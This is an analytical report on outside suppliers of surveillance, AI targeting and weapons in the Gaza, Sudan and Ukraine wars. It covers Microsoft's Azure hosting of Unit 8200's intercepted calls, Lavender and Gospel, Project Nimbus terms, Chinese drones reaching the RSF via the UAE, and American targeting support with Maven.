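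Before it moved to Azure, the unit had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. On Azure it could keep the calls of millions, and officers could go back to the conversations of people who had interested nobody at the time. Sources in the unit described the aim as "a million calls an hour". That would be more than four calls a day for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, so it sounds more like a slogan than a measurement. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, although it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The archive of calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report.

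An Israeli intelligence officer described the next steps to AP. Software on Azure transcribes and translates the recordings. The officer can then search for a term or pattern, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages in which people give each other directions. The officer compares these with the army's own AI systems to work out a location, and can also start from those systems and look for matching calls.

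Storing a call takes no AI, but transcribing and translating it use machine learning. Errors from the two steps add up because the translation software works only from the transcript. If each step got 95 sentences in 100 right, about ten in 100 would reach the officer with a mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model Whisper sometimes invents text that nobody spoke, though the data AP saw did not show which OpenAI models the army used. The military told AP that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew.

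Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by catching people who spoke of becoming martyrs. The evidence for the storage is strong, since leaked documents support the interviews and Microsoft later confirmed part of it. Only anonymous officers have linked the archive to particular strikes, and no outsider has matched a recording to a strike.

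### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli army's own systems drew public attention before its cloud contracts did. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender uses phone and social data to give each person a score. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports on that system from interviews with six intelligence officers. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 26 working days.

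The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. If that means one in ten of the people it marked, a list of 37,000 would contain some 3,700 who were not militants. It can hardly mean one in ten of everyone scored, because Gaza has over two million inhabitants and the errors would then outnumber the people on the list several times over. Even the figure of 3,700 depends on who counted as a militant when the army checked, and the data behind the system included some civil defence workers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports no sign of a process for correcting the model once it was in use.

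A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when a marked person came home. Aircraft then struck the house, often at night with the family inside and sometimes after the target had left, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The Conversation quotes a former officer who called Gospel "a mass assassination factory". The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, writes that Gospel could quickly add hundreds of targets and that senior officers disagreed about whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny.

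The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in April 2024, telling The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing sources and that it uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one (The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF confirms that it first used Gospel in an operation in 2021 and that the system suggests objects for an analyst to examine (IDF, 2024). Under the army's procedures, an analyst must check each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike.

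Much of the army's reply concerns rules, while the officers described what happened in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes a similar comparison and observes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The army told AP in 2025 that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The two sides do contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts anything. The army has not released records of how long analysts spent on each name, which could settle much of the dispute.

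### What Israel made and what it rented

No published evidence shows that Lavender or Gospel is an American product. Palantir, a partner of Israel's Defence Ministry since 2024, says that the Israeli systems predate the partnership and do not depend on Palantir's technology. Microsoft says it never built surveillance or targeting software for the ministry.

| Part | Maker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
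| Lavender | Israeli military | The army confirms it exists but denies that it predicts who is a militant |
| Gospel | Israeli military | The army confirms that it suggests targets; its speed is reported |
| "Where's Daddy?" | Israeli military | Reported |
| Rating of text messages by "danger" | Unit 8200 | Reported |
| Storage for the calls | Microsoft | Microsoft confirms storage in the Netherlands; the content is reported |
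| Transcription and translation | Microsoft | Microsoft confirms selling translation; its use on intercepted calls is reported |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, through Azure | Purchases appear in leaked records; the tasks are unknown |

Microsoft's claim is accurate about finished products but omits the work of its staff. An officer who had worked with Azure staff on a surveillance system called them "people who are already working with the unit". Their help resembles what Huawei's technicians allegedly gave the police in Uganda, except that in Israel the help was itself the product, and the ministry bought it by the hour.

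It is less clear how much Israel needed the cloud services it rented. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit significantly less than moving to Azure. However, the colonel in charge of the army's computing said in 2024 that its systems had run out of capacity when the ground invasion began, and that civilian providers had supplied the extra capacity. The army could probably have built the storage itself in time, but it would have had more trouble replacing the language models.

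### The cut-off of September 2025

Microsoft first responded to the August report by denying that it had known of any surveillance of civilians. It said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The IDF denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it to store or process data. On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

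On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This is very hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. Smith said Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of a ministry unit's subscriptions. He did not name the unit, but sources told the Guardian that it was Unit 8200. Smith also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

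Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left these findings unchanged. The company promised five changes, none of which would let it see more of what a customer stores: stricter review before it signs national security contracts, closer control of employees' security clearances abroad, periodic policy reviews, clearer guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

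### What the inquiry could establish

Covington worked from Microsoft's own business data, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Nobody opened the ministry's files. These records can show which unit paid for a subscription, how much data it stored and in which country, which AI services it used, and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the purpose. They cannot show whose voices are on the recordings or what an officer did after listening.

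This makes the May 2025 statement much weaker than it sounds. Even if the calls had helped to plan strikes, a search of invoices and emails would very probably have found no trace of it, because the army does not send its strike orders to its suppliers. The search would also have found nothing if no strike had ever drawn on the calls, so its result is little evidence either way. The final summary does not return to the question of harm.

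Privacy does not fully explain what the first review missed. Covington also worked without the customer's content, but found signs of prohibited use that the earlier reviewers had not. Microsoft said in August that the new allegations were more precise, and a newspaper's description of a storage account in the Netherlands would make it easier to find. The first review may also have relied on the wrong people. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that some employees managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and that staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters.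 Microsoft's summary does not mention his departure or the question of loyalty.

Security clearances can also let a client limit what its supplier knows. A supplier's engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a system is for but be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States.

Microsoft has a serious reason not to open customers' files, because a cloud company that did so whenever a newspaper made an accusation would lose hospitals, banks and other governments as customers. But this rule protects the ministry's privacy, not that of the people in the recordings, who never consented. Without reading every file, a provider could look for warning signs in its usage data, such as vast amounts of Arabic audio being transcribed. A contract could also require a military customer to admit an independent auditor after a credible allegation.

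Microsoft suspended the services on evidence that fell short of proof, then gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. A company that can do this doesn't need to see a customer's files to enforce its rules, but it does need to know where to look, and Microsoft learned that from journalists.

Companies' terms of service are also less firm than law. In May 2025 Microsoft described its terms as forbidding use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, this would bar an army from using the service in any attack, lawful or not. Microsoft enforced its much clearer ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Companies can rewrite their terms at will. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google removed a promise not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

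### The services that continued and the data that moved

Microsoft disabled a set of subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including Azure, translation and cybersecurity. In its statements, it does not explain why it stopped there. Closing only the offending accounts suits an army less well than a bank or retailer with one department that broke the rules, because army units share intelligence and the ministry controls hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of those, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Human Rights Watch and other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities.

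Money is one possible reason. In 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, published by Haksöz Haber, a Turkish outlet fiercely hostile to Israel, reports that Microsoft also sold Israel about $125.4 million of software licences in the war's first year. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked, The National reported.

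An Israeli security official told AP that the cut-off would do "no damage" to the army's capabilities. An official would say this even if it were false, but the timing makes it believable. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the suspension. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the IDF commented at the time.

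If that is right, the cut-off took away a tailored workspace and some AI tools but left the unit with its data. Files are easy to copy, and a customer that expects to lose its account will copy them first. The unit still had to move thousands of terabytes and rebuild its software elsewhere, but the cut-off was far from decisive because another provider was willing to accept the unit as a customer.

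According to Globes, the ministry's computing units have already shifted much of their work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry wants to renew the Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simple products such as desktop software.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to Israel's government, including its security services and army, for at least seven years. Microsoft also bid but lost. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian described the contract's terms, drawing on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract.

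According to the documents, the two companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms of service or company policy changes. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy penalties. Israel may use any service in the catalogue as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and does not resell the technology. In a memo, government officials welcomed the companies' agreement to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. Officials had worried that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts might end the service. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they accepted these conditions.

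The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, allows law enforcement to demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. Under another clause of the contract, a provider under such an order must pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the requesting country's telephone code within 24 hours of handing over the data. An American request (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) a payment of 3,900. If even that payment would break the court's order, the provider must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that the demand "might collide" with American law.

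Amazon answered that it has no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and Google called any suggestion of illegal activity "absurd". Neither company would say whether it had ever sent such a payment, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Google has long maintained that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", in the words of a spokesperson quoted by KQED. Israeli security sources say the army has used Nimbus infrastructure extensively. Both could be true, since a contract directed at civilian ministries can still be open to the army.

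If the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon or Google would break its contract if it withdrew services as Microsoft did, and would have to pay for doing so and defend itself in court. The digital rights group EFF wrote in 2026 that neither company had taken meaningful action. It conceded that definitive public proof of misuse had not emerged for all the providers, but called waiting for such proof "willful blindness".

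More evidence about Amazon appeared in November 2026 in documents that The Guardian obtained. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) summarises the documents, according to which the Israeli army had transferred 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) describes the recognition technology as Amazon's and adds that the army had told the company what it was doing. If both claims are true, Amazon supplied the AI as well as the storage, and its 2025 statement that it has no "visibility into their workloads" was at best incomplete.

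### Washington and the European regulators

The American government plays little visible part in this case. Microsoft's three statements mention no order, licence or objection from Washington, though that does not rule out private conversations. Smith stressed that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides for itself what to sell. Lawfare concluded from the case that companies now have "kill switches" over state surveillance, a power people had associated with governments. By contrast, elected leaders made the decision to interrupt American intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, and they had to defend it. In the Nimbus papers, the United States appears mostly as a danger because its courts might demand Israel's data.

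In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry also warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, the Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, see a doctor, pray or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the complaint rests on internal Microsoft records that came from a whistleblower and were reviewed by Amnesty International's Security Lab. The records indicate that servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication.

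On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The Dutch complaint may matter more because European data protection law lets a regulator demand access to personal data that a company holds. If the authority takes the case, it could ask for the kind of content that Covington never opened.

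## Chinese drones that reached Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

A drone's maker has little control over it after delivery, whereas Microsoft could close some of the Israeli army's accounts. Chinese-made drones and bombs have reached Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that fought for the government until April 2023 and has been at war with the regular army since. The RSF controls most of Darfur, a western region under a UN arms embargo. Investigators think the weapons came through the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf state that buys arms from China and the West. The UAE denies this.

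The RSF is therefore an indirect client, relying on a buyer who relied on a great power. The war has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced some 13 million (Lederer, 2026, *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue*). Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) puts the likely death toll at 150,000 or more.

Much of the identification comes from Amnesty International and the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University's school of public health. Amnesty examined pictures of bomb fragments for *Advanced Chinese weaponry provided by UAE identified in breach of arms embargo* (2025), and the Yale lab studies satellite images.

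### What the weapons can do without a pilot

| Weapon | Type | What it can do without a pilot's input | Evidence that the RSF has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong II | Armed drone | Follow a programmed route | Amnesty International names it as an RSF drone |
| FH-95, also called CH-95 | Surveillance and strike drone, wingspan about 12 metres | The same | Satellite images of Nyala airport since December 2024 |
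| GB50A | Guided bomb | Steer to a chosen point after release | Photographed fragments with markings |
| BZK-005E | Long-range reconnaissance drone that can carry missiles | Follow a programmed route | Satellite images of Nyala since May 2026 |
| Delta-wing attack drone | Flies into its target; range 1,500 to 2,000 km | Fly to set coordinates | Satellite images of Nyala since May 2025; maker uncertain |

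The third column describes what weapons of each type can generally do. Photographs of fragments and satellite images do not show software, and Amnesty and the defence publisher Janes describe fins, wingspans and payloads without mentioning machine learning. No weapon in the table is therefore graded even "reported" for AI. A weapon can follow a route or steer towards coordinates using only satellite navigation and conventional control software. A BZK-005 could send its video to recognition software on the ground, as American drones do with Maven, but there is no public evidence that the RSF has such software.

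The number of people involved is much better documented. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that up to 2,000 former Colombian soldiers had worked for the RSF and directly operated combat drones and artillery (Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (2026)). Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale lab, said in Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* (2026) that the delta-wing drones need a ground control station and a satellite link. A drone that flew to fixed coordinates would need neither after launch, so somebody can probably watch or redirect these drones in flight.

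### The bomb fragments from al-Malha

On the night of 9 March 2025, an RSF drone attacked a site near al-Malha, a town in North Darfur, possibly targeting the army. Local media and a Sudanese human rights organisation reported 13 deaths. Amnesty inferred the supplier from photographs of the weapon's remains in three steps, some stronger than others.

Amnesty first identified the bomb as a GB50A, made by Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company. The tail section had distinctive fins and brackets, and the font, colour and stencil style of the markings matched reference pictures. Nobody had documented the GB50A in a war before, so there was no earlier wreckage for comparison, but the match is still convincing. The link between the fragments and this particular strike is a little weaker. Amnesty spoke to four relatives of witnesses but not to any witnesses. The relatives said that the RSF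 had killed the witnesses after taking the town, which Amnesty could not confirm.

Chinese drones such as the Wing Loong II and the FH-95 can carry the GB50A bomb, and according to Amnesty only the RSF flies those two models in Sudan. This suggests that the RSF dropped the bomb, unless the army has secretly acquired a Chinese drone of its own.

Amnesty's final inference, that the UAE "almost certainly" re-exported the weapons, relies partly on a different weapon, the Norinco AH-4 howitzer. In late March 2025 the army filmed one among equipment that the RSF had abandoned in Khartoum. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a public record of arms deals, lists the UAE as the only country that has imported the AH-4 from China, in 2019. That record does not cover the bomb, and it would not include a secret sale of howitzers to another buyer.

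A howitzer delivered in 2019 could have reached the RSF before April 2023, while the RSF was still part of the Sudanese state. In June 2024 the UAE defended its earlier aid by saying that Sudan's government had asked for it. But the markings on the GB50A bomb give 2024 as its year of manufacture, so it cannot have been pre-war aid. It is much more likely that the UAE supplied both weapons than that the RSF has a second source of new Norinco equipment, of which there is little sign. No delivery record for the bomb is public to confirm this.

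### Measuring a drone from orbit

The RSF reopened the airport at Nyala, the capital of South Darfur, in September 2024. Within months, the Yale lab saw three drones there on satellite images and identified them as FH-95s. According to allAfrica, the lab did not identify the supplier. Later reports call the same drones CH-95s.

A satellite image taken by Vantor on 6 May 2026 showed a larger aircraft. The lab's analysts measured a wingspan of 18.8 to 19 metres, a length of about 10 metres and a tail 4.5 metres wide, mounted on two booms with a propeller behind. After comparing these measurements with drones of similar size, including the American Reaper and the Iranian Shahed 129, they identified the aircraft with high confidence as a Chinese BZK-005, most likely the export version (Onuoha, 2026, *Chinese Long-Range BZK-005 drone spotted at Nyala Airport*).

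Measurement alone does not easily distinguish the BZK-005 from Pakistan's Shahpar III. *New UAV type deployed to support Sudan's RSF*, Binnie's report for Janes, says the Shahpar III looks very similar but has a stated wingspan of 19.8 metres. That is only 0.8 metres more than Yale's upper figure, and Janes measured about 18 metres, so the two teams' measurements differ by as much as the drones' wingspans do. The better reason to rule out the Shahpar III is that it has not entered service. Janes called the BZK-005 the "best match", which is more cautious than press reports that Janes had confirmed the finding. Both teams examined the same image, so their agreement is a check on their reading of it and adds no separate evidence.

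If the aircraft at Nyala is a BZK-005E, it greatly extends what the RSF can see. The BZK-005E can fly for up to 40 hours, has a range of roughly 2,400 km and can carry 370 kg. Its equipment can include cameras, radar and receivers for enemy signals, but the image cannot show which of these the aircraft carried.

The record of buyers is much less helpful for the drone than it was for the howitzer. Sudan Tribune's *Advanced drone linked to UAE state company spotted at Nyala airport* (2026) reports that Mauritania is the only confirmed export customer, although Yale also counts at least three of the drones in Indonesia. There is no published sale to the UAE. Yale links the drone to the UAE because International Golden Group, a distributor majority-owned by the Emirati state arms company EDGE, had displayed it at trade fairs in Abu Dhabi. The displays show that the UAE had a way to buy the drone,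 but Norinco has also shown it in Paris and Russia.

### The route to Nyala and the UAE's denial

Physically identifying a weapon shows where it was made, but investigators need other evidence to show how it travelled. Raymond says his lab tracks cargo flights from Abu Dhabi to bases in countries near Sudan, where the planes switch off their transponders and fly on to Nyala between one and three in the morning. This pattern fits covert supply very well but does not show what the planes carried.

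In January 2024 the UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, said that allegations of arms flights from Abu Dhabi to Am Djarass in eastern Chad were credible. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025) maps RSF supply routes from the Am Djarass airport, but the panel could not confirm that military equipment had reached Darfur along them.

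In September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission found that equipment in RSF areas, including AH-4 howitzers and FK-2000 air defence systems, matched systems earlier exported to the UAE, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026). It also found that people and companies "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE had played a significant role in supplying the RSF (Africanews (2026)). In that finding, the mission did not accuse the Emirati government itself. Human Rights Watch came closer to doing so when it used videos posted by Colombian contractors to locate them at two military sites in Abu Dhabi.

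The UAE rejects these allegations. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the country's mission in Geneva said it had provided no arms or other military materiel. According to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, it also told the UN investigators that it had looked into the allegations and found no evidence tying entities under its jurisdiction to mercenary activity. The denial does not explain how a bomb made in 2024 reached Darfur, though the UAE would not necessarily know if it never owned the bomb.

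### What the drones changed

At the start of the war the army had an air force and the RSF did not. Drones extended the RSF's reach, but they were not how it won its territory. Amnesty International's *RSF atrocities in El Fasher ‘a stain on the conscience of humanity’* records that the RSF already held four of Darfur's five state capitals by November 2023, a year before Yale first saw Chinese drones at Nyala.

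In early May 2025 the army destroyed an aircraft at Nyala, and the RSF retaliated with drone strikes on Port Sudan (Sudans Post's *Yale Analysis confirms aircraft destruction at Nyala Airport* (2025)). Port Sudan, a Red Sea city about 1,500 km from Nyala, was the army's seat of government and the hub for foreign aid. Civilians fled, according to Agence France-Presse's *UAE supplying Sudan paramilitaries with Chinese-made weapons*. Satellite images showed 13 long-range drones near Nyala airport during the assault (TimesLIVE's *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones near RSF base could worsen Sudan conflict* (2025)). The images show that the RSF had drones able to reach Port Sudan, but not whether it used these drones in the strikes.

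El Fasher, the last state capital in Darfur outside RSF control, was under siege from May 2024 to October 2025. The RSF shelled it almost daily, attacked it with drones, blocked food until famine spread, and built 57 km of earth walls around it. On 19 September 2025, a drone hit a mosque during dawn prayers and killed about 70 people, including 11 children, according to Arab News. Ten days later, the Yale lab counted 43 attack drones and 36 launchers at Nyala and warned of an imminent attack (Sudan Tribune's *RSF readies massive drone fleet for imminent attack in Sudan* (2025)).

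The RSF launched its final offensive on 26 October. Its fighters executed hundreds of people as they tried to cross the walls, and the UN mission found "the hallmarks of genocide". Survivors told Amnesty mostly of shootings, beatings and rape by fighters standing in front of them. Drones and howitzers helped wear down the city and its defenders, but the fighters needed only rifles to carry out the massacre. The siege had already lasted seven months when Yale saw the first Chinese drones.

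Analysts differ on how the supply affected the war. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Arab News that the RSF could not have made its recent territorial gains without weapons from Abu Dhabi, and that these weapons had produced a stalemate. Raymond says in the same article that the RSF uses its long-range drones because it is losing. These views are compatible if the drones let a weakening force keep fighting. However, Arab News is Saudi-owned and plainly hostile to the UAE's role, and neither man measures the effect of the weapons.

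By early 2026, drones had become the main cause of civilian deaths in Sudan's war. They killed 880 civilians between January and April, more than 80 per cent of all civilian conflict deaths in those months, according to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. The total for those four months was therefore below 1,100, or fewer than 275 a month. In the first half of 2025, the UN human rights office counted at least 3,384 civilians killed by all weapons, mostly in Darfur, or about 560 a month. The known monthly toll had roughly halved, probably because ground fighting had slowed. Both counts include only deaths that the UN could document, and the killings at El Fasher fall between the two periods.

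The 2026 figures cover both sides. The worst RSF attack that the UN mission describes was on 4 December 2025 in Kalogi, South Kordofan. Drones hit a kindergarten, then rescuers and a hospital, killing 114 people, about 60 of them children.

### The army's own drones

Sudan's army also buys its drones abroad. The UN mission found that the army had expanded its fleet with foreign systems since late 2023, about a year before the first Chinese drones appeared at Nyala, so the RSF's drones were partly a response to the army's. Wreckage from strikes in Darfur and Kordofan matched the Turkish Bayraktar Akinci, and Radio Dabanga has also reported Iranian Mohajer-6 drones. The mission also identified Yiha III attack drones. Sudan Tribune calls these Chinese in its summary, but the Yiha III is usually described as a Turkish and Pakistani design.

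On 20 March 2026 the army struck a teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, twice, killing 70 people and wounding 146. The mission called its findings on the army's outside support "preliminary", so the record on the RSF's suppliers may be much fuller partly because of where investigators have looked. Turkey's support for the army is widely known, however. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, met President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Ankara in June 2026, and Sudan War Monitor's *Sudan’s RSF Acquires New Drones and Armored Cars* (2026) calls Turkey the army's leading supplier of drones.

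### An embargo on one region

The Security Council banned arms supplies to armed groups in Darfur in 2004 and extended the ban to all the warring parties there in 2005. The embargo covers only Darfur. Delivering a drone to the RSF at Nyala breaches it, as did the bomb at al-Malha, but delivering a Turkish drone to the army in Port Sudan does not. The howitzer captured in Khartoum was also outside the embargo zone, although it had probably crossed Darfur to get there. The 2005 resolution also forbids offensive military flights over Darfur, and the Panel of Experts found that the army's air strikes there violated the flight ban.

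Enforcement of the embargo has been weak. The Council's sanctions committee can freeze assets and ban travel, and in April 2026 it listed a retired Colombian colonel based in Abu Dhabi, Álvaro Andrés Quijano Becerra, and his wife for recruiting contract crews. There is no inspection force at Nyala, and Sudan War Monitor describes the embargo as technically in effect but "not enforced".

In August 2026 the United States proposed extending the embargo to the whole country and to drones and dual-use technology. Denmark, Britain and France supported the proposal, while China, Russia and Sudan's government opposed it, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Russia, which backs the army, asked why Washington wanted this just when government forces had the advantage. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, argued that a wider embargo would worsen the humanitarian situation and might break up the country.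 Washington withdrew the proposal, and on 8 October the Security Council extended the existing measures to 11 December 2026 (Boechat, *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*, 2026).

The UAE says it favours a nationwide embargo, which would require little of a state that denies sending anything. An embargo would hurt the army more than the RSF, because the army buys openly from governments that might comply, while the RSF's deliveries to Nyala are already illegal. A wider ban could still help a little by covering the commercial parts and satellite equipment that a drone fleet needs, and by preventing traffickers from listing a lawful destination in Sudan on their paperwork.

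### Whether end-use conditions could have stopped the re-export

Human Rights Watch describes three sales to the UAE whose terms forbade re-export: Serbian thermobaric munitions, Bulgarian mortar shells and a French system that protects armoured vehicles. All three products ended up with the RSF. A source with access to the contract told Human Rights Watch about the Serbian terms, and the Bulgarian and French manufacturers confirmed theirs. The route from the Emirati army to Sudan is unknown in each case, and the Serbian and French equipment may have moved before the war. Campaigners and journalists discovered the diversions.

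Norinco's contracts are not public, and the company did not answer Amnesty's April 2025 letter. China's export control law, in force since December 2020, requires foreign end users to promise not to pass controlled items on without official permission. If the UAE bought the GB50A, it either broke that promise or had Beijing's permission to pass the weapon on. Yale's researchers have called on China, as the producer of the BZK-005 and a permanent member of the Security Council, to explain how the drone reached the RSF.

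A written promise alone was never likely to stop a buyer willing to breach a UN embargo, but a seller can refuse the next order. UN experts had named Abu Dhabi as a source of the RSF's weapons in January 2024, and Amnesty had earlier documented Emirati transfers of Wing Loong drones to Libya, so anyone selling bombs made in 2024 had been publicly warned. The Arms Trade Treaty, which China has joined, requires exporters to weigh that risk of diversion, but few sellers acted on it. Britain has licensed about £377 million of arms to the UAE since July 2024, according to Amnesty.

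Refusal also works less well once the buyer can make the weapon itself. Onuoha writes that a joint venture between EDGE and a Chinese state company has built Wing Loong II drones in the UAE since 2021. China could still hold back engines, spare parts or guided bombs, and drones use up bombs quickly. The delta-wing drones have another weak point, the satellite link that Raymond describes. Whoever runs that service could block the terminals immediately if someone recovered and traced one.

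## American targeting support to Ukraine

Ukraine's army fires its own weapons, but since 2022 the United States has helped it find many of its targets. Washington has far more control over this intelligence than China has over a Chinese-made drone in Darfur, because American staff release each item and can stop at any time. The United States stopped for six days in March 2025 and, according to Ukraine, for three days in October 2026.

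### From warnings to coordinates

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College covering 2021 to 2024, is the fullest public account of how American intelligence sharing with Ukraine grew. At first the United States mainly passed on warnings. In January 2022 the CIA's director, William Burns, told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport near Kyiv and fly in troops. Russia attacked the airport on the first day of the invasion, and American intelligence helped the Ukrainians repel the assault.

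By early March 2022 American agencies were sending Ukraine reports on Russian positions through a secure portal, usually 30 minutes to an hour after receiving the information. This was fast enough to hit a supply depot, but often too slow to hit a moving vehicle. In February the Pentagon had ordered more than 300 people from the headquarters of the army's XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden in Germany. Over the next few months a joint centre developed there, where American, allied and Ukrainian officers worked as Task Force Dragon.

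The raw data came from satellites, intercepted communications and aircraft flying just outside Ukraine's airspace. Analysts in Wiesbaden combined it and drew up prioritized lists of targets. From May 2022 they sent the Ukrainians only the coordinates and priority level of each target, without revealing how they had found it. They tried this first on a single stationary target and soon afterwards on several targets in one battle. Ukrainian commanders decided whether to attack.

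The Americans were more involved when Ukraine used HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that fires satellite-guided rockets. The task force reviewed Ukraine's target lists and advised on where to place the launchers and when to fire. A permanent organisation replaced it in late 2022 and grew to 430 people.

Many of these details come from a single investigation by Adam Entous, published in The New York Times in March 2025. Jones cites it repeatedly, so Jones's account does not independently confirm it. Other reporting supports the general picture.

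### How Maven marks and ranks objects

Jones does not name the software that the Wiesbaden analysts used. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the United States had used Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, to give Ukraine the locations of Russian equipment. The XVIII Airborne Corps had been developing its use of Maven for years.

Maven's vision models learn from pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. When a model receives a new satellite image, it returns boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score for how well the contents match that label. The software shows the analyst only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. As in facial recognition, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more objects.

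Aiming a rocket at an object marked by a box in a satellite image requires the object's coordinates on the ground. Software calculates these from the position and angle of the satellite and the height of the terrain. Even small errors matter, since a rocket that lands 50 metres from a command post may do little damage to it.

Maven also shows data from different sensors on one map. If a radio signal comes from the spot where the model has marked a command vehicle, the analyst has a second reason to believe the label. Staff officers rank the kinds of target, for example air defence radars above supply trucks, and software can then sort confirmed objects by priority and by how recently they were detected. Maven also helps American forces choose weapons, but Ukraine made that choice, sometimes with American advice.

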